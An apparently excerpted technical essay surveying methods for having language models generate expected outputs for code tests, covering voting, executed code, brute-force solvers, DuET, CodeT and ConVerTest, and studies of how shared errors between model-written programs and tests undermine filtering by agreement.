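Small models are still poor at predicting expected outputs directly. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) graded labels for 114 contest problems, counting only inputs on which three accepted programs gave the same output. A version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B was right 27.8% of the time, and the newer Qwen3.5 9B, with its reasoning mode off, 50.1%. Each reply could contain up to three test cases, and all of them were correct in only 2.5% of the first model's replies and 5.1% of the second's.

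Models that reason at length do better. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) asked models for ten test cases per problem and used the tests to pick the best of five programs of varying quality. On 164 short Python problems, they picked the best program 76.8% of the time with tests from GPT-4o and 88.2% of the time with tests from o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025. The measure depends on both the choice of inputs and the accuracy of labels, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the labels.

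### Taking a vote

A model may give different answers to the same question, so one can ask for ten predictions and keep the most common one. This takes ten times as much compute as a single prediction, though the requests can run at the same time.

Suppose the label is "yes" or "no", and each prediction is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five is then right 84% of the time. If each prediction is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, so voting is less accurate than a single prediction. When a label has many possible values, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. If four of ten predictions give 2 for the amount 6 and the other six give six different numbers, 2 still wins.

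Han and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo predict the expected outputs of 442 tests from LiveCodeBench. A single prediction was right 65.8% of the time, and the most common of ten predictions was right 74.2% of the time. This gain depends on the wrong predictions differing from one another. Arithmetic slips usually produce different wrong answers, but a model that misunderstands a sentence in the problem may misunderstand it the same way all ten times.

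### Running code written for the purpose

Computers are much better than language models at carrying out long calculations, so the model can write code to do that part. Li and Yuan's method, TestChain, works in two stages:

1. One prompt asks the model for a varied set of inputs.
2. For each input, a separate conversation gives the model access to a Python interpreter. The model writes a few lines of code, reads the result, and continues until it can write the label. After five rounds, the system makes it answer.

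In one of Li and Yuan's examples, the task is to decide whether the product of two fractions is a whole number. For 2/5 and 5/2, the model multiplied the fractions and then called a function that did not exist for that type of number. After the interpreter returned an error, the model tried another check and reached the correct label, "true".

On the hard problems, access to Python raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 61.5% to 71.8%, a much larger gain than from separating inputs and labels. On the easier problems, TestChain as a whole raised accuracy from 84.6% to 90.2%. But each input takes several requests, so labelling five inputs could take about thirty requests.

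Han and colleagues used a simpler version because the original code was not public. Their model writes a complete program in one go, and the computer runs it on the input. With GPT-4 Turbo, the labels were right 69.4% of the time with one program and 75.5% of the time with a vote over ten. With ten votes each, running code beat direct prediction by only 1.3 points, or about six tests out of 442.

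One reason is that a small bug can ruin a correct idea. In another of their examples, a program has to put the smallest possible numbers first in a list, but may swap two numbers only if they differ by no more than a given limit. GPT-4 Turbo correctly planned to group the numbers that swaps can connect, sort each group, and put the sorted numbers back from left to right. But its code put them back in the order in which it had discovered the positions. For the list 5, 3, 4 and a limit of 1, that order is first, third, second. The code would therefore run without crashing and return 3, 5, 4, a plausible label, instead of the correct 3, 4, 5.

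Code written for labelling is also not very independent of the program under test. If the same model writes both programs as complete solutions, the labelling program is in effect another candidate solution, and there is no special reason to trust its output.

Newer models have made this method much stronger. *rStar-Coder* (2025) describes a system in which QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, writes 16 programs for each problem. The system runs them all on at least 50 inputs and accepts the outputs if enough programs, normally at least 60%, agree on the entire set. Otherwise, it discards the problem. In a check on 64 problems with known solutions, a majority vote over the programs' outputs gave the correct answer for 96.8% of 3,150 inputs.

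GPT-4o scores 12.7% on the same check when it writes inputs and outputs directly. The comparison favors the vote, which uses 16 programs from a reasoning model, while GPT-4o gives single answers without reasoning at length. Adjusting for these differences would still not plausibly close the 84-point gap.

*X-Coder* (2026) reports similar accuracy with programs by DeepSeek-R1, on 500 published problems with 20 tests each. The labels were right 94.4% of the time with four programs, 94.7% with eight and 95.1% with sixteen, so quadrupling the number of programs removed only about an eighth of the errors. Using a second model helped more, presumably because different models make fewer of the same mistakes. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 89.9% with four programs by R1 and 92.6% with two by R1 and two by Qwen3-235B.

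Those problems were public before the models came out, so the models may have seen some of them in training. In *X-Coder*, human auditors judged the voted labels correct for 87.3% of 150 newly generated tasks. Nearly all the bad labels were empty because the task did not specify how a program should read its input or print its answer. Voting can't catch this error, since the programs all print nothing and therefore agree. *X-Coder* added a simple filter to catch these cases.

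### Trying every possibility

A program that labels small inputs does not have to be fast. In *ALGO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore had the model write a brute-force solver, which produces labels by trying every possible answer and keeping the best one that satisfies the conditions.

For the coin problem, such a solver might look like this in Python:

```python
def fewest_coins(amount):
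    best = amount                      # using only 1s
    for fours in range(amount // 4 + 1):
        for threes in range(amount // 3 + 1):
            for ones in range(amount + 1):
                if 4*fours + 3*threes + ones == amount:
                    best = min(best, fours + threes + ones)
    return best
```

For the amount 6, the program tries up to one 4, up to two 3s and up to six 1s, which makes 2 × 3 × 7 = 42 combinations. Four of them add up to 6:

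- 4 + 1 + 1 uses three coins.
- 3 + 3 uses two coins.
- 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 uses four coins.
- Six 1s use six coins.

The smallest count is 2, so the label is 2, and the greedy program fails the test. Labelling all six amounts from 1 to 6 means checking 99 combinations, which a computer does instantly. The amount 6,002 would require checking about 18 billion, which takes half an hour at ten million per second. In many problems, the number of possibilities grows much faster. If a program has to decide whether to include each item in a list, ten items give 1,024 possibilities and forty give about a trillion. Zhang and colleagues limited each input variable to a length of 10 and skipped any input on which the solver ran out of time.

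The slow program is easier to get right because it almost restates the problem. "Find the fewest coins that make the amount" becomes "go through the combinations, keep those that make the amount, and take the one with the fewest coins". A fast program has to rely on an assumption about coins that the slow one doesn't need, such as that taking the largest coin first always leads to the fewest coins. If the assumption is false, the program is wrong however carefully the model wrote it.

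Zhang and colleagues give an example with a less obvious fast solution. A mechanic of rank r needs r × n² minutes to repair n cars, and the program has to divide the cars so that all the repairs finish as early as possible. Ten cars can be divided among mechanics of ranks 4, 2, 3 and 1 in 286 ways. The best gives them two, two, two and four cars respectively and takes 16 minutes. To write a fast solution, a programmer has to notice that if the mechanics can finish within some time, they can also finish within any longer time, so the program can find the shortest time by repeatedly halving the range of possible times. A programmer can write the brute-force solver without noticing this. The solver's label for this input exposed a faulty greedy program, and a correct program that used repeated halving passed.

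Zhang and colleagues measured the difference with a March 2023 version of ChatGPT. They ignored time limits when they graded the programs.

| Problems | Brute-force program correct | Efficient program correct |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode (35 recent problems) | 88.5% | 41.2% |
| CodeContests (165 contest problems) | 72.0% | 7.9% |
| HumanEval (simple functions) | 70.1% | 72.5% |

The advantage is very large on contest problems and absent on HumanEval, which makes sense because most HumanEval tasks spell out what to compute and leave nothing to search for. For a task such as removing the spaces from a string, the "brute-force" program is the same as the ordinary solution.

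The method also requires little from the model, which writes one solver and one program that generates random inputs. Each further label then takes only computing time. ALGO discards any solver that fails the examples in the problem statement and has the model write another, which removes some bad solvers with little extra work.

For each problem in CodeContests, the researchers then used different sets of tests to choose one of 20 programs that ChatGPT had written. The chosen program was correct for 4.4% of the problems with the examples from the problem statement, 6.8% with tests that ChatGPT wrote directly, and 12.0% with brute-force labels. The scores are low because most of the programs were wrong.

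A brute-force solver can still have bugs, and they usually affect more than one label. Suppose the model forgot the "+ 1" in the second loop above, so the loop stops one step early. The solver then never tries 3 + 3 and labels the amount 6 with 3, as the greedy program does. But it also never tries a single coin of value 3, so it labels the amount 3 with 3. The greedy program correctly returns 1 there, so the outputs differ, and anyone can see which is right. With inputs this small, a person can also check a few of the solver's labels by hand.

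A misread problem statement is harder to detect. If the model thinks the problem allows only one coin of each value, an exhaustive search under that wrong rule will label the amounts 2 and 6 impossible, but its labels for 1, 3, 4 and 5 will be correct. Using a different algorithm protects against bugs and false insights, but it still solves the problem as the model understood it.

In the more recent *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a model invents a contest problem and writes both an efficient solution and a brute-force one. The system accepts the problem only if the two solutions give the same output on every test. Human experts judged 94% of the accepted problems correct, so about 6% were faulty even though their two solutions agreed.

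### Following an outline

Han and colleagues had the model write an outline, known as pseudocode, and then follow it in text, which is another way to avoid bugs in code. An outline can contain "sort each group and put the numbers back from left to right" without any of the details that went wrong in the code for the list-swapping problem. For that problem, GPT-4 Turbo got the right label by following its outline.

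Each prediction takes two requests, one to write the outline and one to follow it. As in direct prediction, the model usually fails by losing its place or inventing a fact about the input.

The outline alone did not help. With ten votes each, GPT-4 Turbo was right 74.1% of the time with an outline and 74.2% without one. On a smaller set of 76 tests, Mistral Large fell from 59.2% without an outline to 46.3% with one. Working through real code in text was no better than following an outline, and GPT-4 Turbo was right 72.2% of the time that way on the larger set.

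Combining the outline with executed code helped because the two methods fail on different problems. Han and colleagues' full method, DuET, collects ten outputs from running programs and ten from following outlines, then takes a vote over all twenty. It was right 81.1% of the time, 5.6 points more than the vote over executed programs alone.

DuET had twice as many votes as the methods it beat, which could explain part of its gain, though a further comparison suggests not much of it. When the researchers combined outlines with code that the model worked through in text, accuracy was only 73.6%, so the gain seems to require actually running the code.

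DuET also has two refinements. The first doubles a method's votes if all its valid outputs agree. This made a difference of at most 0.7 points for any model, which is not surprising because ten identical votes already win or tie against any other ten. Doubling can change the result only if some programs crash and so contribute no votes. The second refinement, which may matter more, uses a direct prediction if the outputs from the outlines disagree with each other, so DuET is a mixture of three methods.

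This approach takes many requests. Writing ten outlines, writing ten programs and following each outline once takes 30 requests for one input, or 40 if each method uses its own outlines. The programs can be reused for further inputs, but the model has to follow the outlines again for each one.

Han and colleagues also split the results by whether the generated code was correct, using the set of 76 tests:

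| Method (GPT-4 Turbo) | Code correct | Code wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run the code | 100% | 39.4% |
| Follow an outline in text | 86.7% | 53.9% |
| DuET | 97.3% | 51.1% |

The 100% is true by definition, since the "correct" group contains only problems where the code passed every test. Faulty code still gave the right label 39.4% of the time, because a program can be wrong on some inputs and right on others. DuET came close to the best method in each group, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which group a problem belongs to.

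The figures are approximate. On the same 76 tests, the three methods scored 74.3%, 69.1% and 81.6% overall, and no split of the tests into two groups would make the table's figures average to all three scores. Han and colleagues must have scored the two comparisons somewhat differently.

It is unclear how much of DuET's advantage would remain with current models, which write fewer bugs and lose their place less often. *TREAT* (2025) reports that GPT-5 correctly predicted the output of every Java program in its test, although that is code execution, not labelling. The newest model Han and colleagues tested with DuET was QwQ-32B, on difficult tasks that use many software libraries. They measured only how well the labels picked out correct programs. DuET raised the share of correct choices from 24.0% to 25.3%, which is too small a gain to rely on.

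### When the labels come from the candidates

One way to label an input is to run several candidate programs on it and take their most common output. People often want labels so they can choose among those candidates, but these labels are least reliable when most candidates are wrong, which is when good labels would be most valuable. Han and colleagues call this the zero-advantage problem, after a training method that compares each answer's score with the average for its group. If every answer has the same score, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing.

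Consider 20 candidate programs for the coin problem and a test on the amount 6:

- If 14 programs are correct and six are greedy, the most common output is 2. The test removes the greedy programs, and the chance of picking a correct one rises from 70% to 100%.
- If 14 are greedy and six are correct, the most common output is 3. The test removes the correct programs, and the chance falls from 30% to zero.
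- If all 20 are correct, the label is right but there is nothing to remove.

Han and colleagues suspect that a similar effect explains a disappointing result for TestChain. They had Llama 3.1 8B write 20 programs for each of 554 easy contest problems, then used five labelled inputs to choose one of the 20. The baseline with direct predictions was CodeT, a 2023 method that favours groups of programs that pass the same tests.

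| Source of the labels | Chosen program correct |
|---|---|
| No labels, random choice | 33.9% |
| Direct prediction (CodeT) | 54.2% |
| Running generated code (TestChain) | 48.6% |
| Following outlines | 55.9% |
| DuET | 57.4% |

TestChain's labels were much better than none for choosing a program, but worse than direct predictions. Yet on LiveCodeBench's own labelling tests, running code had produced more accurate labels than direct prediction (46.3% against 34.0% for Llama 3.1 8B). The likely reason is that the errors in TestChain's labels matched the errors in the candidate programs, while the errors in the direct predictions were more random and favoured no particular faulty program.

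Han and colleagues offer this explanation after the fact, as a hypothesis. One other result fits it. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B on HumanEval, where 79.2% of the candidates were already correct, TestChain trailed CodeT by only 1.7 points (83.0% against 84.7%). Han and colleagues did not group the problems by the share of correct candidates, which would have tested the hypothesis more directly.

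A vote can pick the correct output even when most candidates are wrong. Six correct programs can outvote 14 faulty ones if the faulty ones give many different outputs. Whether the outputs differ depends partly on the input. For the amount 5, the greedy program and the correct one both return 2, so the vote cannot separate them. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a model trained to find inputs on which candidates disagree. The system groups the programs by their outputs on each input and scores each program by how often it is in the winning group. These inputs worked much better than random ones and, on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, better than the official test inputs. The method cannot help when most candidates share one fault, because the faulty output wins the vote even on inputs that reveal the fault.

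### Problems with several correct outputs

All these methods assume that each input has one correct output. Suppose the coin program has to return the coins themselves instead of their number. For the amount 9, both 4 + 4 + 1 and 3 + 3 + 3 use three coins, the fewest possible. If the stored label is "4, 4, 1", a correct program that returns "3, 3, 3" fails the test. So does one that returns "4, 1, 4", unless the test ignores order. These failures are false alarms, even though the label is correct.

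Such problems are common. Of the 26,600 programming contest problems collected in *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 25.4% needed a special function to judge the output because plain text comparison was not enough. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), six out of 39 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad needed one. *CodeContests+* (2025) points out that even a single correct answer can take several forms, since a decimal number may differ in its last digits and some programs print an extra space or line break. It also mentions a clue in the problem statement, a phrase that invites the program to output any valid solution.

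Voting can pick a wrong answer on these problems even when most of the programs are correct. Suppose ten programs run on the amount 9. Three return 4 + 4 + 1, three return 3 + 3 + 3, and four return 4 + 3 + 1 + 1, which uses one coin too many. The wrong answer wins with four votes, although six of the ten programs are correct. A rule that discards problems without enough agreement would discard this one too.

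The published accuracy figures mostly leave this difficulty out. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) excludes every problem that needs a special judge, and Liang and colleagues used only problems with exact outputs. Figures from such studies do not apply to tasks such as "return any shortest route".

The simplest remedy is to change the question so that only one answer is right. The answer can be the number of coins, or it can be a list of coins in descending order, with a rule for choosing between equally short lists: take the one with the larger coin at the first place where they differ. The alternative is a checker, a small program that accepts any valid output. For the amount 9, it would check that every coin is a 1, 3 or 4, that the coins add up to 9, and that there are three of them. The minimum of three is still a label, but a brute-force solver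 can compute it.

A model can also write the checker, but the checker may be wrong too. *CodeHacker* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to find an invalid output that the checker accepts and a valid one that it rejects. Zhou and colleagues have a model write 40 example outputs with a verdict for each, then three different checkers, and they keep the checker that agrees with the most verdicts. This should remove careless mistakes, but it works less well when the model misreads the problem, because the same model writes the verdicts.

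### Which method for which problem

No study has compared all these methods on the same problems, so the table rests partly on how each one tends to fail.

| Kind of problem | Method to try first | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that takes a few steps to apply | Direct prediction with a vote | The model misreads the rule every time |
| A long calculation that is simple to program | Run generated code, if possible from two different models | A bug that gives a plausible answer |
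| A search for the best or the number of possible answers | Brute-force solver on tiny inputs | The search misses some possibilities |
| Logic that is easy to describe but awkward to code | DuET | High cost, or an outline that is wrong to begin with |
| Choosing among mostly faulty programs | Brute-force solver or direct prediction | Labels that repeat the candidates' mistakes |
| Several correct outputs | Reword the task to have one answer, or write a checker | A checker that is too strict or too lenient |

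## When code and tests agree because they share an error

Once a model has written several programs and test cases for a problem, a computer can quickly run every program on every test. Many methods for filtering self-generated labels start from the resulting table of passes and failures, which requires no trusted solution. They keep the programs and labels that agree with each other and discard the rest.

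Agreement between a program and a label is good evidence that both are correct if their errors tend to differ. When one model writes both, they can share an error. The filter then keeps the error and may discard a label that would have exposed it.

### Choosing a program by agreement

The best-known filter dates from 2022, when models often needed many attempts to solve a simple problem. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 47.0% of the 164 HumanEval problems with a single program, but for 92.1% of them at least one of 100 programs was correct. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, tried to pick out a correct program without any trusted tests. Their method, CodeT, works as follows:

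1. The model writes many programs for a problem.
2. With a different prompt, the same model writes many test cases. The researchers removed the examples from the problem description so that the model could not copy them.
3. A computer runs every program on every test case.
4. Programs that pass exactly the same test cases form a group.
5. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of test cases they pass.
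6. CodeT picks any program from the group with the highest score.

Chen and colleagues call this "dual execution agreement", because a group scores well if its programs agree with the tests and with each other. In their example, the task is to return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. A third program passes four tests, but no other program passes the same four, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT picks one of the first two programs, although the third passes more tests.

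CodeT raised code-davinci-002's score on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. When Chen and colleagues ignored the labels and chose from the largest group of programs with matching outputs, the score was 55.1%, so the labels added another 10.7 points. On the much harder problems in CodeContests, CodeT raised the score from 0.7% to 2.1%.

The paper states two assumptions behind the score. The first is that the programs and tests are independent samples from the model. The second is that wrong programs vary so much that two of them rarely pass the same tests by chance. Without the second assumption, there would be little reason to multiply by the number of programs, since a large group might contain many copies of a common mistake.

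Suppose a model writes ten coin programs, seven greedy and three correct, and labels the amounts 1 to 6 correctly. The greedy programs pass five tests and score 7 × 5 = 35, while the correct ones pass all six and score 3 × 6 = 18, so CodeT picks a greedy program even though every label is right. For the correct programs to win, 36 to 35, the model would have to label seven amounts on which the greedy method fails, such as 6, 10 and 14.

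### Discarding tests by agreement

The same table can also be used to filter out invalid tests. In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) do this for programmers who want tests before they have a program. Before filtering, only 35–51% of the tests that a small Gemma model wrote for BigCodeBench, a set of realistic programming tasks, were valid. For a much larger Qwen model on a set of 161 simpler problems, the range was 54–73%.

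The ConVerTest method begins with the tests. The model writes a varied set of inputs without expected outputs, completes each one several times, and keeps the most common completion. Separately, it writes several programs, generates and answers questions about each one, and revises the program if the answers reveal a flaw. ConVerTest then groups the programs as CodeT does, but scores each group by the number of tests passed times the square root of the number of programs in the group, which reduces the influence of group size. It takes one program from the highest-scoring group as the reference and discards every test that this program fails.

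In Taherkhani and colleagues' experiments, ConVerTest raised the share of valid tests by up to 39% over the baselines. Voting on the completions alone raised it by 7–19%, so comparing the tests with programs removed many bad tests that voting had left in.

The square root helps in the coin example, but not enough. The greedy group scores 5 × √7, or 13.2, and the correct group scores 6 × √3, or 10.4. Three tests on which the greedy method fails would now reverse the result, instead of seven. The example has only one such test, so a greedy program becomes the reference. The zero-advantage problem then recurs in another form, because ConVerTest discards the test for the amount 6, the only one that could reveal the fault.

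Taherkhani and colleagues justify the comparison by treating the programs and tests as "independent high-confidence artifacts". But the same model generated both from the same description, so their independence needs evidence.

### What an agreement is worth

If exactly one of the program's output and the test's label is wrong, they disagree. If both are wrong, they agree only if they give the same wrong output.

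Suppose a program is wrong 20% of the time and the label is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 20% × 10% = 2% of the time. If half of these double errors match, the program and the label agree on a wrong answer 1% of the time. If they share many of their errors, both might be wrong 8% of the time, with 90% of the double errors matching. They would then agree on a wrong answer 7.2% of the time, even though each is as accurate as before.

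| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 78% |
| Exactly one wrong | 26% | 14% |
| Both wrong, different outputs | 1% | 0.8% |
| Both wrong, same output | 1% | 7.2% |
| Total agreement | 73% | 85.2% |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 1.4% | 8.5% |

Before filtering, 10% of the labels are wrong. When errors in the code and tests are independent, the filter removes nine out of ten wrong labels, and only 1.4% of the remaining labels are wrong. When the code and tests share errors, the filter removes fewer than three in ten wrong labels, and the remaining labels are almost as unreliable as the original set.

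Programs pass their tests more often when the code and tests share errors, so a developer who judged the two systems by pass rate would choose the worse one. Training that rewards agreement might also teach a model to write code and tests that agree even when both are wrong.

A single wrong idea is enough to put the same error in the code and its test. If a model uses the greedy method to find the fewest coins for an amount, both in its program and when it labels the tests, the two will give the same wrong number wherever that method fails, and the test will pass. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, both give 3 for the amount 6, although 3 + 3 uses only two coins. Both give 4 for the amount 10, although 4 + 3 + 3 uses only three.

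A careless slip, such as the label 5 for the amount 6, matches neither the greedy program's output nor the correct program's, so the filter discards it. Like voting, filtering by agreement removes slips but not misconceptions, however many samples the model writes.

The value of agreement between a program and a label depends on how often both are wrong together and how often their wrong outputs match. Few studies measure either rate directly when the same model writes both the program and the label, but related cases provide plenty of evidence.

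### How often programs fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models could write code. In N-version programming, introduced in 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains the hope that separate versions will contain different mistakes, so that two correct programs can outvote a faulty third.

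Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had 27 students each write a program from the same specification. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. According to Shape of Code, each program got a different set so that the tests would not screen out the same faults from all of them.

The programs were very reliable, and six of them never failed in the million tests. But two programs failed together on 551 tests, and as many as eight failed on a single test. The number of joint failures was about 100 standard deviations higher than expected if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming "must be used with care", which is milder than the result might suggest. Voting can still help when errors are correlated, but the benefit can't be calculated by multiplying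 the failure rates.

Two answers from one language model presumably have more in common than the work of two students. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured joint failures for twelve models on 224 contest-style problems. Each model wrote programs in five languages with three kinds of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had required an acceptance test.

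One study compared programs in pairs. If two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests and their failures are independent, they should share 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9 failures on average. If they fail the same three tests, the overlap is 3 standard deviations above that prediction. Across all pairs, the overlap averaged 2.04 standard deviations above the prediction on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest values a problem allows. The overlap was significantly higher than predicted for 65.9% of pairs on ordinary inputs and 71.8% on edge cases. Agreement is therefore less informative on edge cases, which testers choose to expose faults.

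The prediction treats all tests in a category as equally difficult, so some of the overlap may only reflect tests that are hard for every program. For a filter, the cause of a joint failure matters less than whether the wrong outputs match. Nogueira and colleagues recorded which tests each program failed, so their results mainly show how often programs fail together.

In the same study, a single program passed every test for a problem 88% of the time, on average. A majority vote over three programs raised this to 90%, and a vote over five to 91%. These gains were only 43–44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and 24–27% when all the programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference to how much the failures overlapped, even though one prompt explicitly asked for unconventional solutions.

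The researchers read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems to see whether different patterns of failure had different causes. In one problem, a program has to decide whether values on a grid are connected. Thirty-four faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignored where the values were. A tester who looked only at which tests failed would have thought these errors were much more diverse than they were.

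### How often wrong answers match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 models each answered 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. In the second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

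These figures do not apply directly to test labels. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and some may be chosen to match common mistakes. A program's expected output can be almost anything, so two unrelated slips will rarely produce the same result, but two programs or labels based on the same wrong method almost always will. The rate for labels probably depends mostly on the mix of slips and misconceptions, and as models make fewer slips, misconceptions may account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

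The effect of model strength is less clear. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. These findings could both be true, because Kim and colleagues counted matching wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same tests. Mistakes in the benchmark's answer key may also explain part of the trend Kim and colleagues found, since two models that both give the right answer would appear to share an error if the key is wrong. The evidence doesn't justify assuming that better models make more independent mistakes.

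### A model's programs on its own tests

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Triangle*, came closer to the case that matters here, a program and a label by the same model. They used 200 problems from AtCoder, a contest site, and models including DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They ran each model's programs on three kinds of test:

- The official tests have trusted inputs and labels.
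- In the "self-random" tests, the model generates random inputs, and an official solution labels them.
- In the "self-direct" tests, the model writes both the inputs and the labels.

Pass rates were up to 5% higher on the self-random tests than on the official ones, and up to 40% higher on the self-direct tests. For some of the hardest problems, a model that never wrote a correct program could still pass every test it had written.

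Label errors unrelated to the programs' errors would have lowered the pass rate by failing correct programs. For it to rise so far, wrong labels must often have matched wrong programs, or the inputs must have been too easy to expose the faults. The self-random tests suggest that easy inputs explain only a small part of the rise. However, inputs that a model writes directly, along with their labels, may well be easier than random ones, so shared errors may not explain all of the remaining gap. Both percentages are the largest differences that Zhang, Ma and colleagues found, and the typical difference was smaller.

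The programs also tended to fail the same tests. The researchers listed which tests each faulty program passed and failed, then compared the lists using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Most pairs of model-written programs scored above 0.8, while programs by human contestants varied much more. Programs drawn from several models had a wider range of errors than programs drawn from one.

Self-written tests were still of some use because the models failed some of them, which revealed real faults. A failure shows that the program or the label is wrong, whereas a pass could mean that both are right or that both contain the same mistake.

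### Does a second model family help?

An obvious response to shared errors is to have one company's model write the program and another's write the labels. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models, found that this sort of pairing helps. One model solved problems in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, and another judged whether each solution was correct. The researchers measured the verifier's gain as the share of accepted solutions that were correct minus the solver's accuracy. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the solutions the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

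Verification helped most when the two models came from different families, and least when a model checked its own work. The gains also shrank as the models' answers became more similar. A model that was better at solving problems was more likely to accept a wrong solution if it had written the solution itself. The verifiers judged finished answers, which is a different task from working out a label, but the preference for familiar reasoning could affect both.

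Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps to show how much a second family can achieve. Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of the two models, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors. On claims that are false, the rate at which both models are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

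The same formula applies to a program and a label. With error rates of 20% and 10%, the probability that both are wrong is 2% + ρ × 12%. In the earlier example this probability is 8%, so the correlation is 0.5.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, using a simple classifier to read each model's true-or-false classification from its internal activations. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The results below use these correlations in the coin example and assume that 90% of double errors match.

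| Change | Correlation | Both wrong | Share of agreements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 0.36 | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| Different family | 0.26 | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Same family, half as many wrong labels | 0.36 | 4.1% | 4.5% |

In this example, using a second model family helps a little, but halving the labels' error rate helps more. Gorbett and colleagues also found that family made little difference on average. Pairs from different families both accepted a false statement 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, same-family pairs did slightly better, at 8.4% compared with 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so whether a pair shares a family is a poor guide to how often both will accept a false statement.

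Mixing models seems to help more for generated code. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, voting among three programs achieved 44% of the possible gain when the models were mixed, compared with 27% when they were not. But no pair of models beat the best single model. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS together solved 97% of the problems they attempted, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. The percentages cover only programs that had passed the basic tests. Adding a weaker model can introduce more new errors than it removes shared ones.

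Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, compared a fresh conversation with a different model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, such as a room-booking system, from written requirements and wrote tests for them. A verifier that had not seen the builder's conversation or tests then wrote further tests, first from the requirements alone and then with access to the code. The researchers measured how many of 46 deliberately planted faults each set of tests detected:

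| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh conversation | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in a fresh conversation | 85.1% |

The same model in a fresh conversation detected more faults than the builder, but the model from another company did not. The fresh verifier had another advantage besides independence, because the researchers showed it altered programs that its tests had missed and let it add more tests. In a separate condition, where it wrote tests from the requirements alone, its tests still detected 90.6% of the faults.

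This is weak evidence against using a second model family. Sion and April compared one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task. More importantly, all the programs Sonnet built were correct, so there was no misreading for the builder and verifier to share. Sonnet's own tests missed faults because they left some behaviour untested. A second model might be most useful on ambiguous or difficult problems, where two models could reach different answers.

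A fresh conversation seems the sensible first step, since it is the easiest change and lets the model label the tests without seeing the reasoning behind the program. A second model is worth trying next if it is about as accurate as the first, and their disagreements show which labels to check. Even so, agreement between two model families is much weaker evidence than the independence formula suggests.

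### Labels written after seeing the code

The extreme case of a shared error is a label copied from the program's own output. The label then always matches the output, so if the program is wrong 20% of the time, 20% of the agreements are wrong, compared with 8.5% in the example with shared errors.

Models can write tests that repeat the code's errors even when nobody asks them to copy its output. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested four models on correct and faulty code from 24 Java projects. The models were more likely to write expectations that matched what the code did than what it was supposed to do. They did up to 15.4% better when the tests had names chosen by developers rather than generated automatically, perhaps because a good name indicates some of the intended behaviour.

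The problem is most serious in regression testing, where programmers write tests to check that later changes do not break anything. Such tests usually treat the code's present behaviour as correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, October 2026) examines what happens when that behaviour is wrong, using 145 pull requests (sets of proposed changes) from the large Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas.

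For each pull request, the researchers made small changes to the code, such as replacing one arithmetic operation with another. They kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but that some model-written test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them, and wrote a test for the changed lines. It could revise the test for up to six rounds until the test passed on the faulty code. Finally, the researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version:

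| Result on faulty code | Result on correct code | Effect of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
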